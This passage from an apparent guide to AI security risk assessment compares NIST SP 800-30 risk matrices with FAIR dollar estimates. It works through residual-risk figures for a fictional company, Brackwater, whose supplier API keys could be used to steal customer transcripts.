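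Anthropic says that nobody took any weights, which is plausible because an API key lets someone use a model but not copy its files. But the public has only the company's statement to rely on. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so.

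In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that audits should cover information security and models used internally, as well as public products. They propose four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest as a baseline. At that level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, mainly using API access and some non-public information. Such an audit could reveal a lot about how a model behaves but little about who can copy its files. The next level takes months and includes staff interviews, internal security documents and records of past incidents. It would be a more realistic minimum for judging weight security, and a simulated attack would add direct evidence.

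Developers have good reason not to publish their weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues accept that public documents can leave out details of vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see those details. A developer could still publish the auditor's name, the class of attacker the testers imitated and whether the testers reached the weights. Without this information, an outsider should treat a claim such as "we meet SL3" as unproved and use a wide range for the likelihood of theft.

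### Rating risk with a matrix

Once the assessor knows how well the controls work, they need to rate the remaining risk. NIST's guide to risk assessments, SP 800-30, provides a matrix for this. The assessor chooses a level of likelihood and a level of impact, then finds the corresponding level of risk in the matrix.

| Likelihood (score out of 100) | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
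|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high (96–100)** | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **High (80–95)** | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **Moderate (21–79)** | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| **Low (5–20)** | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Very low (0–4)** | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

A manager can understand the result quickly, and the assessor can rate harm to people without giving it a monetary value. NIST acknowledges that different experts may give quite different ratings unless each level has a clear definition or good examples. It suggests writing down the reason for each choice.

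The bands are very broad. NIST calls the likelihood figures scores, not probabilities, but many assessors will be tempted to read them as percentages. If they do, cutting a likelihood from 20% to 5% would leave the rating unchanged, but a rise from 20% to 21% could move a risk from low to moderate. A 4% yearly chance of a catastrophe would count as a low risk, but the frontier developer in the earlier example would accept only 0.1%.

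NIST's method can also rate a loss as more likely than the attack that causes it, which is impossible. The assessor uses a table to combine the likelihood of an attack with the likelihood that an attack would cause harm. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* points out that the table turns a moderate likelihood of attack and a very high likelihood of harm into a high likelihood of loss. The institute promotes a rival method, but its criticism is correct. NIST lets organisations use other rules, such as taking the lower of the two levels. That rule avoids the impossible result but can still overstate the risk. If an attack has a 50% chance of happening and a 50% chance of causing harm, the rule gives 50%, but the chance of loss is 25%.

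### Rating risk in money

The alternative method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Like the risk models of Murray and colleagues, it calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the cost of a successful attack.

Elastic's *A FAIR perspective on generative AI risks and frameworks* applies this to a customer service chatbot. The analyst first specifies the asset (sensitive data), the threat (prompt injection) and the loss (data leaked in the chatbot's answers). The analyst then estimates each factor to calculate a range of possible financial losses.

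A company can compare that range with the price of a control. It can also add up expected losses across its assets, which it cannot do with ratings such as "moderate". NIST warns that several moderate risks can together amount to a higher one, but its matrix cannot show this.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates. Elastic writes that if there is no data, the range may be anywhere from 0% to 100%, with 50% often used as the most likely value. Suppose Brackwater used these values for the chance that an attack succeeds, and assumed one attack every two years and a cost of $2 million. Its expected annual loss would be $500,000, with a range from nothing to $1 million. The $500,000 depends on a 50% guess that Brackwater would have made about any attack, even though the figure looks like a finding.

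An average also makes a 20% chance of losing $2 million look the same as a 0.4% chance of losing $100 million, a loss that would probably close a small company. There is no good way to put a price on many deaths or the exposure of someone's medical history. The assessor should use dollar estimates to choose between controls, and record the worst plausible loss and the level on the severity scale beside them.

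### Brackwater's rating

The figures in this example are illustrative and separate from those used earlier to rank Brackwater's controls. Brackwater is assessing the risk that an attacker uses a stolen supplier key to take transcripts. It expects one attack every two years, with a 40% chance of success. That is 0.2 losses a year, or roughly a 20% chance of a loss in any year. If each breach costs $2 million, the inherent risk is $400,000 a year.

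Brackwater then plans two controls. Restricting the keys to the suppliers' own networks should cut the chance of a breach to 8%. Deleting transcripts after 30 days would leave about 82,000 of the 3 million and cut the loss from a breach to $0.5 million. Together, the two controls would reduce the expected loss to $40,000.

Next, the assessor tries the keys from an outside computer and finds that the restriction is only half as effective as planned. It removes 6 percentage points of risk instead of 12, which leaves the chance at 14% and the expected loss at $70,000. The table also shows two worse possible test results.

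| What the tests find | Yearly chance | Cost of a breach | Expected yearly loss | NIST matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both controls work as planned** | 8% | $0.5 million | $40,000 | Low |
| **Key restriction is half as effective** | 14% | $0.5 million | $70,000 | Low |
| **Half as effective, and a backup still holds the old transcripts** | 14% | $2 million | $280,000 | Low |
| **Both controls exist only on paper** | 20% | $2 million | $400,000 | Low |

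The matrix gives every row the same rating because all the chances fall between 5% and 20% and the impact is never very high, but the money estimate shows a tenfold difference.

The last row shows the most common error in rating residual risk, crediting a control because a written policy calls for it. An assessor who read only Brackwater's policy would report $40,000 when the true figure was $400,000. NIST SP 800-30 includes a scale for rating weaknesses that guards against this error. A weakness counts as very low only after someone has fully implemented the fix, assessed it and found it effective. If the fix is only planned, the weakness can still count as high. Brackwater could use a simpler rule and assume that a control has no effect until a test shows that it does.

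The $70,000 estimate also needs a range. If the chance is between 10% and 25% and the cost is between $0.3 million and $1 million, the expected loss is between $30,000 and $250,000. On the central estimate, repairing the key restriction would save about $30,000 a year, which should easily cover a few days of an engineer's time.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under NIST's rules for US agencies, only a senior official with formal authority over the system can accept its risk, and that official can't delegate the decision. The approval comes with conditions and can have an end date. At Brackwater, the chief executive should probably make this decision. The assessor shouldn't, because accepting the risk would give them a reason to rate it low. The engineer who built the controls has a similar conflict.

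Barrett and colleagues list four possible responses to a risk. Brackwater could mitigate this one by repairing the key restriction, transfer it by buying insurance, avoid it by no longer giving suppliers transcripts, or accept it. Insurance would cover some of Brackwater's costs but wouldn't restore any shopper's privacy.

A 14% chance is too high by Brackwater's own standards, even if an expected loss of $70,000 may look acceptable. Brackwater set a limit of 1% a year for theft of the transcripts when such a theft would have caused harm at level 4. With only 82,000 transcripts left, the harm falls to level 3, which might justify a higher limit. But 14% exceeds even the 10% that Brackwater accepted for its weights, at harm level 2. The chief executive should therefore require the repair and accept the present risk only until a set date, perhaps 30 days away. Even a successful repair leaves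 a chance of 8%, so the chief executive would still have to ask for more controls or raise the 1% limit and record why.

### When to reopen the assessment

NIST's examples of events that should trigger a new review include breaches, changes in the supply chain, significant changes to the system, new information about threats and a change in the official who accepts the risk. For Brackwater, they might look like this:

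| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| **Breach at the host or another supplier** | Every key and file the supplier held, and the estimated chance of a breach |
| **New supplier, or a supplier's new subcontractor** | The inventory and who can read each copy |
| **Model trained on new transcripts** | How much text the model has memorised, and the harm level of its weights |
| **New tool for the assistant** | What a prompt injection could now reach |
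| **Failed drill, or a control that someone has switched off** | The credit given to that control |
| **Evidence that cheap AI agents can carry out harder attacks** | The likelihood scores for weaker attackers |
| **New chief executive** | Whether the new person accepts the risk |

Brackwater needn't repeat the whole assessment each time. NIST advises reassessing only the controls that the change affects and reusing earlier results where possible.

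The assessment also needs a fixed review date, because some changes, such as the build-up of old permissions and forgotten copies, are too gradual to trigger a review. Yearly reviews would probably be too infrequent for the likelihood scores, because new AI tools can make them outdated within months.
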